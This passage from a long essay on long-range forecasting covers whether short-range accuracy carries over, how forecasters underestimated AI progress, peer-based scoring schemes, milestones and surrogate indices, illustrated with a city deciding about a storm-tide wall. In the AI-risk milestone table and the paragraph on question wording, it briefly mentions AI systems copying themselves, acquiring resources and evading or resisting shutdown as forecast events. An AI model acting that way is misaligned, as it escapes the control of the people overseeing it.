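This result shows what accurate forecasters believe about 2100, but nobody will know for decades whether they are right. The city would face the same problem if it found that its best short-range forecasters were split between forecasts of 80% and 20% in the same proportions as its worst. Their skill might not extend to fifteen years, or the evidence might be too thin for even skilled people to agree. In either case, the city couldn't use their track records to decide whom to believe.

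Noise could also hide a modest link between skill and worry. In the earlier tournament of 326 volunteers, scores on one half of the questions correlated at about 0.4 with scores on the other half. If the 38-question scores are equally noisy, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as only about 0.13. A study with 169 participants would fail to detect a correlation that small more than half the time.

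Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts over long horizons but not over short ones, and they overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues think people seek confirming evidence more when the result is less likely to embarrass them.

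That may be true, but the pattern also has a more innocent explanation. Someone who expects a danger to appear only after decades of progress should make ordinary forecasts about the next three years and extreme ones about 2100. The same goes for a flood advisor who expects the sea to rise slowly until an ice sheet collapses.

The next group of questions will resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use them to compare accuracy over the first few years with accuracy over five to eight years, which would test the assumption more directly. It will also examine whether people who are accurate over the longer period hold different views about the risks by 2100.

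### Good forecasters who were wrong about AI

The tournament's AI questions showed that a strong general record may not carry over to a new subject, even within three years. Four of them covered scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

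| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results all reflect the same rapid improvement in AI, so they are closer to one result than to four independent ones. One result would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 2.5, while four independent results would favour them by a factor of about 65.

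The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on two climate technologies. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The total was 0.01 million. In both cases the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, as they had with AI, where it made their forecasts more accurate.

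The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

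Some of the errors were very large. In 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, a higher score than most forecasters expected. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

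Todd traces his early mistakes to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. A step from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain may come just before a very large one. He corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

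In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI an anomaly among forecasting subjects because leading forecasters underestimate it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Problems, famous mathematical questions with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. A single 5% event proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the forecasters' methods don't suit AI.

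One surge in AI favoured the optimists, much as the last flood favoured the advisors who predicted it, so it doesn't follow that principals should now trust whoever was most optimistic. Forecasters were also more accurate about some aspects of AI than others. Todd expected revenue to grow faster than now seems likely, but he and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

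### Why long-range forecasts can look more accurate

Public forecasting sites provide much more data, but their records can be misleading. PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists recorded predictions, has more than 47,000 forecasts with known outcomes. The average Brier score was 0.162 for horizons of less than a year and 0.140 for horizons of more than five years. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that people predict the distant future more accurately than the near future.

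The long-range scores were probably better because the questions were easier. On PredictionBook, perfectly calibrated users making the same forecasts would have averaged 0.138 on the short horizons and 0.118 on the long ones. That difference accounts for nearly all of the apparent improvement.

Comparing forecasts made at different times on the *same* question removes much of this problem. In these comparisons, forecasts made further ahead were slightly less accurate on both PredictionBook and Metaculus. This doesn't show whether the people who do best over months also do best over years. Long-range data are also scarce, as fewer than 3% of PredictionBook's forecasts had horizons of more than five years.

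PredictionBook's users also overestimated how often things would happen, especially over long horizons. A rough correction fitted to forecasts of more than five years turns 80% into about 58%, and 20% into about 6%. Applying this correction to the storm tide would be risky, because it worked poorly on forecasts not used to fit it. Still, it shows that a forecaster who is well calibrated over months may need a different correction over years.

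EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions with horizons from hours to years. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were consistently biased in some highly consequential areas. Good average calibration therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on the questions a principal cares about most.

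Sometimes a long-range forecast states a goal rather than a prediction. *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless* (Steil and Schuster, 2026) examines the inflation projections of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. The median projections for two and three years ahead are nearly always almost exactly 2%, which is the committee's own target. They reflect what the committee is aiming for and give almost no information about where inflation will be. A city engineer who says a wall will hold until 2041 because the plan requires it would also be stating a goal.

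### When short-range skill is likely to carry over

Forecasters who are accurate over short periods seem most likely to be accurate over long ones when both sets of forecasts concern the same subject, the subject changes slowly, and the forecasters understand what causes the change. The nuclear questions met all three conditions. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that one might reproduce much of the experts' judgement by asking a few questions, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it fears for its survival, and whether allies or sanctions could persuade it to stop. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years from doing so. North Korea tested a bomb nine years later.

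Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to decline faster when the base rate is unstable, for example if a wave of border changes suddenly begins. They also suggest that the best short-range forecasters may be especially vulnerable to such breaks, because their long-range forecasts stay closer to what a constant risk would imply. This especially concerns a principal with a contrarian advisor, who may be predicting such a break.

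Slow change can also make a skilled advisor less useful to the principal, because simple extrapolation may do as well when a quantity follows a steady trend, as it did in the 2022 tournament. An advisor's record is most useful when the causes are regular enough for an expert to learn but not so obvious that a trend line captures them.

The storm tide only partly meets the conditions. Sea level changes slowly and scientists largely understand why, so an advisor who has forecast it well for several years has a relevant record. The worst storm of the next fifteen years is a rare event, and years of good forecasts for ordinary tides are much weaker evidence that the advisor can predict it. The city should ask the advisor to forecast the sea level in 2041 separately from the chance of a storm surge of a given height. If the advisor and the other experts agree about sea level but disagree about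 storms, an excellent record on sea level gives the city no reason to prefer 80% to 20%.

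## Scoring a forecast against other forecasters before the outcome is known

The scores described so far all depend on the outcome, so the city can't apply them to the storm-tide forecast until 2041. A peer-based score compares a forecast with other people's forecasts, and the city could calculate one within days. It also works for questions that no outcome will ever settle, such as how much damage the wall would have prevented if the city buys the homes instead. But the other forecasters may be wrong, and an advisor who knows better could then lose money by saying so.

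### How reciprocal scoring works

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a method for people who have already proved good at forecasting. An organiser divides them into two groups that can't communicate with each other, and everyone forecasts the same question. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. Forecasters who expect the other group to look hard for the right answer should do best by looking for it themselves.

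Forecasters might also score well without researching the question. Karger and colleagues give an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer zero without any thought, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match, so if they all give the same answer, whichever it is, nobody can gain by changing theirs alone. The organiser doesn't know the right answer, so can't tell whether matching answers came from serious modelling, a quick search or no thought at all.

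To rule out low-effort outcomes, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the serious work and that Bob and Charlie know at least one person will. They also assume that everyone who does the work expects other careful forecasters to reach the same answer. Under these assumptions, Bob and Charlie can win only by doing the work too.

This argument is weaker when the target is a group's median. One diligent person in a group of 50 can't move the median if the other 49 say zero, so the argument works only if most of the group is diligent. It also assumes that careful people will agree, which is an even bigger problem for the city, because its advisor and the other experts have all studied the storm tide and still differ by 60 percentage points.

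Forecasters could also cheat by agreeing on an answer with a friend in the other group. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping the groups' membership anonymous, using more than two groups, and monitoring how forecasters reason about the questions. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 methods of this kind and describes an experiment in which collusion became a serious problem. Online workers repeatedly played a simple game that paid them based on how their reports compared with each other's. They soon settled on false reports that paid better, and were less truthful than people who received a flat fee. Cheating was easy in this game and honest reporting took no effort, so flat pay might work less well for difficult forecasts.

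### A test on questions settled within a month

Karger and colleagues tested their incentive on 1,284 people recruited online. In early June 2021, the participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases in New York, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. In the first, the five people with the best Brier-type scores against the outcomes won $100 each. In the second, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, prizes were drawn at random, so participants had no financial reason to be accurate.

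The table shows each group's median error, standardised so that zero is the average error of the group with no accuracy incentive and lower values are better. That group's median is below zero because a few very poor forecasters raised its average.

| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error across the whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No accuracy incentive | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
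| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, which used each person's middle estimate, reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring, producing about 95% as much improvement. On a second measure, which used five points from each person's range of estimates, reciprocal scoring was slightly but significantly worse, producing about two thirds as much improvement.

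These results are encouraging, but the participants were predicting a panel that knew more than they did, over less than four weeks. As Lehmann points out, this differs from the original idea of two similar groups predicting each other. The instructions also told participants that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. An ordinary participant who tries to match superforecasters will mostly be trying to find the truth. An advisor who thinks the panel is wrong by 60 points can't both match the panel and report what they believe. The experiment shows that the incentive can improve ordinary people's forecasts, but it didn't test whether the method brings out knowledge that the panel lacks.

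### Ranking Covid policies that nobody could check

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used the method on a question that no outcome could settle. They asked two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters how many Americans would die of Covid under each of 11 policies and two combinations. The forecasters assumed each policy would start immediately, so that their estimates wouldn't mix the policy's effects with those of the conditions that lead governments to adopt it. They worked for two weeks, including four days in which they couldn't see their teammates' forecasts, and earned more for forecasts close to the other team's median.

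The teams' rankings of the policies by deaths prevented in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Together, the forecasters estimated that a three-week stay-at-home order would prevent 27,500 deaths, a federal mask mandate 20,750, and a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people 7,500. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to prevent none that year. Their highest estimate was 48,000, for the stay-at-home order, the mask mandate and free masks combined. Their separate estimates for these three policies add up to 65,000, and the lower combined figure makes sense if masks matter less when people stay at home.

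Later studies gave the ranking partial support. Karger and colleagues cite a study of 114 areas in Europe that also found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. Other studies found only weak evidence that contact tracing reduced deaths, and the forecasters had ranked it fourth from last. But several studies also found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, the single policy the forecasters had ranked highest. Karger and colleagues note that the order in their question was considerably stricter than many used in the United States.

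Even a close match would prove little. The 2021 Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that a forecaster could match the best scientific paper on the subject just by finding it and reporting its results. Two teams that did this would also agree with each other.

Total deaths provided a more direct check, and the forecasts were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, but the country recorded almost 379,000. For 2021, the forecasters' median estimates gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths, but there had been nearly 317,000 by late September. The forecasters could still have ranked the policies correctly. But their pay depended on agreeing with each other, so it would not have exposed an error they all shared. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect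 "shared misconceptions."

### What a dissenter earns by hiding the truth

Suppose the city pays its advisor $100,000 × (1 − (q − m)²), where q is the advisor's report and m is the panel's median. The advisor believes 80% but expects the panel to say 20%. An honest report would earn $64,000, while a report of 20% would earn $100,000. If the advisor reports 20%, the city will hear 20% from everyone and build the wall without learning that anyone disagreed.

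An advisor who is unsure what the panel will say scores best by reporting the panel's expected median. If the panel has a 10% chance of finding the advisor's evidence and moving from 20% to 80%, the best report is only 26%.

Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make private information rare. Suppose an advisor has read an obscure foreign article, and each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding it. The chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the advisor has good reason to use the article.

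This reply depends on each member having a 10% chance of finding the article. If the chance is only 1%, the whole team will miss it 61% of the time. Even if a single discovery would convince everyone, the advisor's best report would then be 44%. The chances may not be independent either. If the evidence is an unpublished survey of the seabed, all 50 members will miss it for the same reason. It may also not be enough for one member to find the evidence, because the median won't reach 80% until about half the team is convinced.

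Adding experts to the team helps least when everyone has the same evidence and the advisor interprets it differently. The other experts may, for example, have already read the advisor's argument about ice sheets and rejected it. In the 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, four months of discussion barely changed the two sides' views, even though participants had an incentive to persuade each other.

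Of the 19 Covid forecasters who completed an anonymous survey, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven estimated that their answers differed from their beliefs by only about 15% on average, but nothing in the tournament had given anyone a strong reason to depart from the other forecasters' views.

### Why sharing a starting point makes matters worse

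Karger and colleagues also present a mathematical model in which honesty is the best strategy. Each forecaster has a private estimate and wants their forecast to be close to both the truth and the average of the other forecasts. The model assumes that forecasters have no shared expectation before they form their estimates. Someone whose private estimate of the highest tide is 4 metres therefore expects both the truth and the others' average to be 4 metres, and has no reason to report anything else.

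Experts who have read the same reports usually share an expectation. In the earlier example, everyone expects a 3-metre tide. The advisor's private estimate is 4 metres and is as reliable as the shared expectation, so the advisor's honest forecast is 3.5 metres. The advisor expects the others' private estimates to average 3.5 metres too. Each of them will move only halfway from 3 metres towards their private estimate, so their honest forecasts should average 3.25 metres.

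An advisor who wants to match the others will therefore report less than 3.5 metres. If the others reason the same way, their average will be even closer to 3 metres, so the advisor will have to lower the report again. If matching is all that matters, this continues until everyone reports 3 metres and nobody's private evidence has any effect. If forecasters care equally about matching and the truth, the advisor ends up reporting 3.33 metres.

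Lehmann gives a simpler example of the same problem. Two people earn a reward if they give the same label to a picture of an animal. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx will do better to write "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the exact species.

### Finding skilled forecasters before their questions settle

Peer-based scores may be more useful for choosing forecasters than for paying them. As the earlier algebra for the Brier score showed, the forecaster whose probability is closest to the event's true chance has the best expected score. Nobody knows that chance, but individual errors partly cancel out in an average, so the consensus is often closer to it than most individuals are. Ranking forecasters by their distance from the consensus can therefore put them in roughly the right order long before the outcomes are known.

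*Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, 2023) combined proper scores for settled questions with peer-based scores for unsettled ones. According to Lehmann, this combination predicted forecasters' final accuracy in two past tournaments better than scores from settled questions alone, though the advantage shrank as more questions settled. The peer-based scores predicted accuracy very well in one tournament but hardly at all in the other, and Lehmann found no explanation for the difference.

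*The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that small groups, and even single forecasters, chosen for their peer-based accuracy later made forecasts almost as accurate as those of much larger crowds. This could help a city that can't afford a large panel. But a forecaster who reliably thinks like the crowd can stand in for it and still be unable to correct its mistakes.

The earlier comparison of an alarmist with a selective advisor, in which the consensus was 20% for each of 100 events, illustrates the problem.

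| Advisor | Average squared distance from consensus | Brier score after the events |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the consensus | 0 | 0.16 |
| Selective | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Alarmist | 0.36 | 0.52 |

The peer-based score correctly puts the alarmist last. But it also ranks someone who adds nothing above the advisor with the best forecasts.

The city could reduce this problem by using peer-based scores only on routine questions about tides and rainfall, to remove careless candidates, and judging the disputed storm-tide forecast separately. It should also avoid telling candidates that closeness to the consensus counts, because that would give them a reason to copy it.

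### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

The economist Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward unpopular opinions in 2004, called the Bayesian truth serum. It asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Part of the reward is for predicting the others accurately. The rest depends on whether the person's own answer is more common than people predicted:

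reward for an answer = ln(share of people who gave it ÷ share that people predicted)

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone alarmed by new ice-sheet data will expect others who have seen the data to be alarmed too. People who haven't seen it will underestimate how common that reaction is. The alarmed person therefore expects "yes, the tide will come" to be more common than the group predicts, and can expect to score best by giving that answer.

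Suppose 30 of 100 experts answer "yes", but the experts predicted that only 15% would. Each "yes" receives ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, and each "no" receives −0.19. The minority scores higher even though 70% of the experts disagree with it.

A lone dissenter doesn't get this protection. If the advisor is the only one of the 100 to answer "yes", and the experts predicted that 5% would, the advisor's answer scores −1.61 while "no" scores 0.04. "Yes" would score above zero only if the experts predicted that less than 1% would choose it, which is unlikely if they have all heard of the advisor.

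A related method uses the same two questions to choose an answer instead of paying people. It picks whichever answer is more popular than predicted, so it would choose "yes" in the example with 30 dissenters. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that the method can find the right answer when the majority is wrong. But MIT quotes Prelec as saying it works when there is "enough information in the crowd", and there may not be enough if only one person has the crucial evidence. Lehmann cites a later study in which the method did not significantly outperform a simple majority vote.

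The truth serum also needs many participants who start from the same beliefs, and it can't score a probability directly, so forecasters have to choose from a list of answers or ranges. Its scores can follow a pattern that no reasonable measure of accuracy would produce. Lehmann describes a study that used it for long-term energy forecasts. Experts who predicted that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11% to 25%, or by more than 50%, would have received high scores, while those who predicted a rise between the two would have received a negative one.

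Most tests of the truth serum didn't explain the formula. The researchers told participants only that honest answers would earn the most, and this statement seems to work by itself. In one experiment, people donated 44% of their earnings when the donation was real and said they would donate 77% when it was hypothetical. Those who were told that honest answers would earn the most said they would donate 47%. A professional advisor with a large fee at stake is more likely to study the formula and notice when the statement is false.

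### Using the last forecaster in place of the outcome

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a method that gives dissenters a chance to persuade the people who will determine their pay. Forecasters take turns, and each sees all the earlier forecasts before making one. After every forecast, there is a small chance that the process ends. The last forecast then takes the place of the outcome, and most forecasters earn money according to how much they improved on the forecast before theirs. If the previous forecast was c, the advisor reports q and the last forecast is r, the advisor's score is

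r ln(q/c) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − c))

An advisor who moves the forecast from 20% to 80% gains 0.83 if the last forecast is 80%, gains nothing if it is 50%, and loses 0.83 if it is 20%. If everyone repeats the same figure, they all gain nothing because nobody has improved on anyone else's forecast.

The last few forecasters receive a flat fee because they would otherwise have too much influence over the figure that determines their pay. Someone near the end could exaggerate to pull the last forecast in the same direction. Earlier forecasters have less power to do this because the people after them add their own evidence.

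In theory, this protects a lone dissenter who is right. If the advisor honestly reports 80% and everyone believes the report reflects sound evidence, later forecasters will start from 80%. New evidence may move them up or down, but the advisor expects the last forecast to average 80%, so honesty is the best strategy.

This result requires everyone to be rational, to start from the same beliefs, and to know that the others do too. Each forecaster's evidence must also be independent of the others' given the outcome, and neither too weak nor too strong. The number of forecasters needed can be large. Suppose the organiser wants to guarantee that an advisor's report can't shift the expected last forecast more than one percentage point away from what the advisor believes. According to Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, 21 later forecasters are enough if each one's evidence points the right way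 80% of the time, but the number rises to 149 if it does so only 60% of the time. A city whose experts all use the same flood model may have only a few independent sources.

The later forecasters must also trust the advisor. If they dismiss the report and return to 20%, the advisor loses as much as a successful dissenter would gain. If the advisor expects them to end up at 50% regardless of the report, the best report is 50%.

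Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments on their design, and the evidence on similar markets is limited. Lehmann describes a test in which online participants traded on the proportion of black balls in an urn. Markets that paid according to their own closing price were as accurate as markets that paid according to the truth. But many participants failed a comprehension check, so they may not have realised that the two kinds of market differed. In another experiment with 78 people, markets that paid on their closing price did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

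### Scoring today's forecast against one made in 2031

Another option is to score a forecast against one made a few years later, when more evidence has accumulated. Astral Codex Ten discusses a reader's suggestion for forecasting whether the American economy will be larger than China's in 2100. People would predict what forecasters will say in about five years, those forecasters would predict what the next group will say five years later, and so on until 2100. For the storm tide, the city could score the advisor against a panel in 2031, that panel against another in 2036, and the 2036 panel against what has happened by the end of 2041.

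If each panel knows everything its predecessor knew and uses it well, the best prediction of the next panel's forecast is the best forecast available now. The advisor's task is harder because the next panel might repeat its predecessor's mistake.

Suppose the advisor and the other experts each spread their probability evenly over the fifteen years. The advisor sees a 27% chance that the storm tide will come by the end of 2031, in which case the panel's forecast will be 100%. If no tide has come and the panel still uses the other experts' method, its forecast for the remaining years will be 14%. The advisor's best report is the average of these two figures, weighted by what the advisor believes:

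0.27 × 100% + 0.73 × 14% = 37%

This is much better than the 20% that reciprocal scoring would encourage, and just above the level at which the buyout becomes worthwhile, but still less than half of what the advisor believes. If there is also a 50% chance that a panel that has seen no tide will have adopted the advisor's view, the best report rises to 59%. It reaches 80% only if the panel is certain to adopt that view.

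A later panel therefore protects a correct dissenter only if convincing evidence arrives in time. It would help an advisor who expects the sea to rise visibly faster by 2031, but not one who expects an ice sheet to collapse in 2037. The incentive also weakens if forecasters doubt that the city will appoint the next panel.

### Paying separately for a belief and a prediction of others' beliefs

An advisor who disagrees with the panel can't both match its forecast and tell the truth, so the city could ask for two figures. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend that every long-range question also ask forecasters to predict another team's answer. The advisor could report a personal belief of 80% and predict that the panel will say 20%. The city would pay for the prediction within days and score the belief in 2041. The advisor would then have no reason to hide the disagreement.

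Accurately predicting other experts' forecasts before they are published would show that the advisor understands how those experts think, but not that the advisor is right to disagree with them. *SAVE 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide forecasting platform that would label peer-based scores for distant claims as provisional and keep them separate from scores based on facts.

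Lehmann also describes choice-matching, which links a distant question to one that will be settled soon. The city could ask each expert whether the storm tide will come by 2041 and also ask for a forecast of the average sea level in 2028. Each expert's pay would depend partly on their own accuracy about 2028 and partly on the average accuracy of everyone who gave the same answer about 2041. An advisor who expects the sea to rise quickly should expect others who answer "yes" to make better forecasts for 2028, and so would do best to answer "yes" too. Advisors would not lose pay for being in the minority. If nobody else answers "yes", the city could pay the advisor for their own accuracy about 2028.

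The method works only if people's answers to the two questions are linked. Researchers in Warsaw tried it by pairing a question about how much people would pay for solar panels with one about donations to reforestation. Only 54% of respondents thought that someone willing to pay more for one would also give more to the other, and 25% thought the opposite. The city would have the same difficulty if the advisor and the other experts expected the same sea level in 2028 and disagreed only about storms.

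## Milestones, consistency tests and commitment in stages

If the advisor and the other experts expect different things over the next few years, the city can learn from what happens without waiting until 2041. A milestone is an earlier, checkable event that is more likely under one view of the distant outcome than under another.

### What makes a milestone informative

Suppose a run of unusually high tides by the end of 2031 is 70% likely if the advisor's view is right and 20% likely if the consensus is right. The city thinks there is a 20% chance that the advisor's view is right. By Bayes' rule, a run of high tides would multiply the odds in favor of the advisor's view by 0.70 ÷ 0.20, or 3.5, and raise the city's estimate from 20% to 47%. The absence of a run would multiply the odds by 0.30 ÷ 0.80, or 0.375, and lower the estimate from 20% to 9%.

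The size of the gap between the two probabilities matters, and so does the chance that the event happens at all. Here are three invented milestones for a city that starts at 20%:

| Event by the end of 2031 | Likely if advisor is right | Likely if consensus is right | City's chance of seeing it | Belief in advisor if it happens | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run of high tides | 70% | 20% | 30% | 47% | 9% |
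| Sea level rises by 2 cm | 90% | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| A large ice shelf breaks up | 5% | 1% | 1.8% | 56% | 19% |

The rise in sea level would bring publicity to the advisor's cause, but it would not help the city judge which side is right, because both sides expect it. The ice shelf event would be the most persuasive of the three, but the city will almost certainly not see it.

An advisor can't make a milestone more favourable just by sounding sure of it. If the advisor had claimed that the high tides were 99% likely, their arrival would raise the city's belief to 55% instead of 47%, but their absence would cut it to 0.3% instead of 9%.

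A milestone also tests only the part of the argument it concerns, so the city should look for milestones that test the point in dispute.

### Why both sides must agree beforehand

Suppose there are ten possible signs of trouble, all independent and with the same 70% and 20% probabilities as the high tides. Even if the consensus is right, there is an 89% chance that at least one will appear by 2031. If an advisor waits and then points to whichever sign appeared, that evidence has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 and should raise the city's estimate from 20% to 22%. If the city forgot about the other nine signs, it would raise its estimate to 47%.

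Each side must also state its own probability. If the advisor could declare that the other experts gave the high tides a 5% chance, the likelihood ratio would rise from 3.5 to 14.

Scientists sometimes settle disagreements through adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly design decisive tests (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, used it to compare rival theories about political ideology and resistance to evidence in two preregistered studies with 6,181 participants. Opponents who disagree about what will happen in 2041 can't run the decisive test before then, so they can only look for earlier events that both accept as evidence.

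### A search for milestones in the debate over AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute organised such a search in April and May 2023, after its 2022 tournament had failed to bring the two sides together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The project's funder and its wider circle referred the experts who made up the worried group. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

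The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance at 25% and the median sceptic at 0.10%. After eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Some of that small change had causes outside the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk.

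Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants therefore looked for questions, nearly all to be settled by 2030, whose answers would change their minds. For each question, they estimated the chance of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe given a "yes". From these and each person's overall estimate of the risk, the researchers could work out the risk given a "no". For example, suppose someone puts the overall risk at 20% and the chance of a "yes" at 35%, and would raise their risk estimate to 28% after a "yes". Their estimate after a "no" must be 15.7%, because the two estimates, weighted by the chance of each answer, have to average 20%.

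The table shows the median answers to some of the questions. "Alignment researchers" study how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: worried / sceptics | Worried group's risk if yes / no | Sceptics' risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
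| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each side would learn most from seeing its own peers change their minds. If the alignment researchers became less worried, the worried group would become much less worried too, but the median sceptic's view would not change.

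The first question in the table did most to bring the sides together. The median pair of opponents started at 22.9% and 0.2%. A "yes" would widen their gap to about 30 points, because the worried participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. A "no" would narrow it to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would on average shrink the gap from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%. (Weighting the two gaps by the pair's combined 22% chance of a "yes" gives 21.7.) The expected narrowing comes mainly from the worried participant becoming less worried after a "no".

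The gap would stay so large partly because a person's belief today must equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't see more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already contributes the full 0.1%. Seven years are also a small part of the time until 2100, and the groups disagreed about how far to trust long theoretical arguments, a disagreement that no event by 2030 would settle. They were much closer on the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% and 30%. The participants may also have missed better questions, and with only 11 people on each side, chance could have changed much of the ranking.

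The wording of the questions also caused trouble. Asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture a system defying governments, while a sceptic may picture behaviour that barely meets the definition. One participant objected that a forecast about AI "demonstrating" certain goals was close to meaningless without knowing who would judge. Another question, about whether researchers had solved the alignment problem in principle, was left to a panel chosen by the worried side.

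A principal watching this debate could learn more than the participants expect to, because the principal doesn't need to change anyone's mind. The worried group gave the first event in the table a 25% chance, and the other group gave it 1%. A principal who began with equal trust in both would move to 96% for the worried group's view if the event happened, and to 43% if it didn't. But that would mainly show which group understood AI up to 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that it remains open how far that group should then be trusted about 2100.

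### Predicting a long-run effect from several short-run ones

When an action has been tried on many people or places, data can replace some of the guesswork about how much weight to give each early sign. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early results into one prediction of a later one. The method needs data from an experiment too recent to show the long-run outcome, and a second dataset on people whose early and late outcomes are both known, whether or not they received the treatment.

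Suppose an experiment with smaller classes raises maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra maths point predicts a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra reading point predicts a rate 1 percentage point higher. The estimated effect on graduation is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points. More generally, a statistical model predicts the long-run outcome for everyone in the experiment, and the estimated effect is the average prediction for the treated group minus the average for the untreated group.

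The key assumption is that the treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the early results the researchers measured. If smaller classes also teach children persistence, and test scores don't capture it, the estimate will miss that benefit. The method also assumes that the experiment compared similar groups and that early results predict later ones equally well in both sets of data.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-assistance programme from the 1980s. In Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers hid this result and tried to recover it from Riverside's early outcomes and the records of 13,725 people in three other places.

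| Early data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 4 quarters | 11.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

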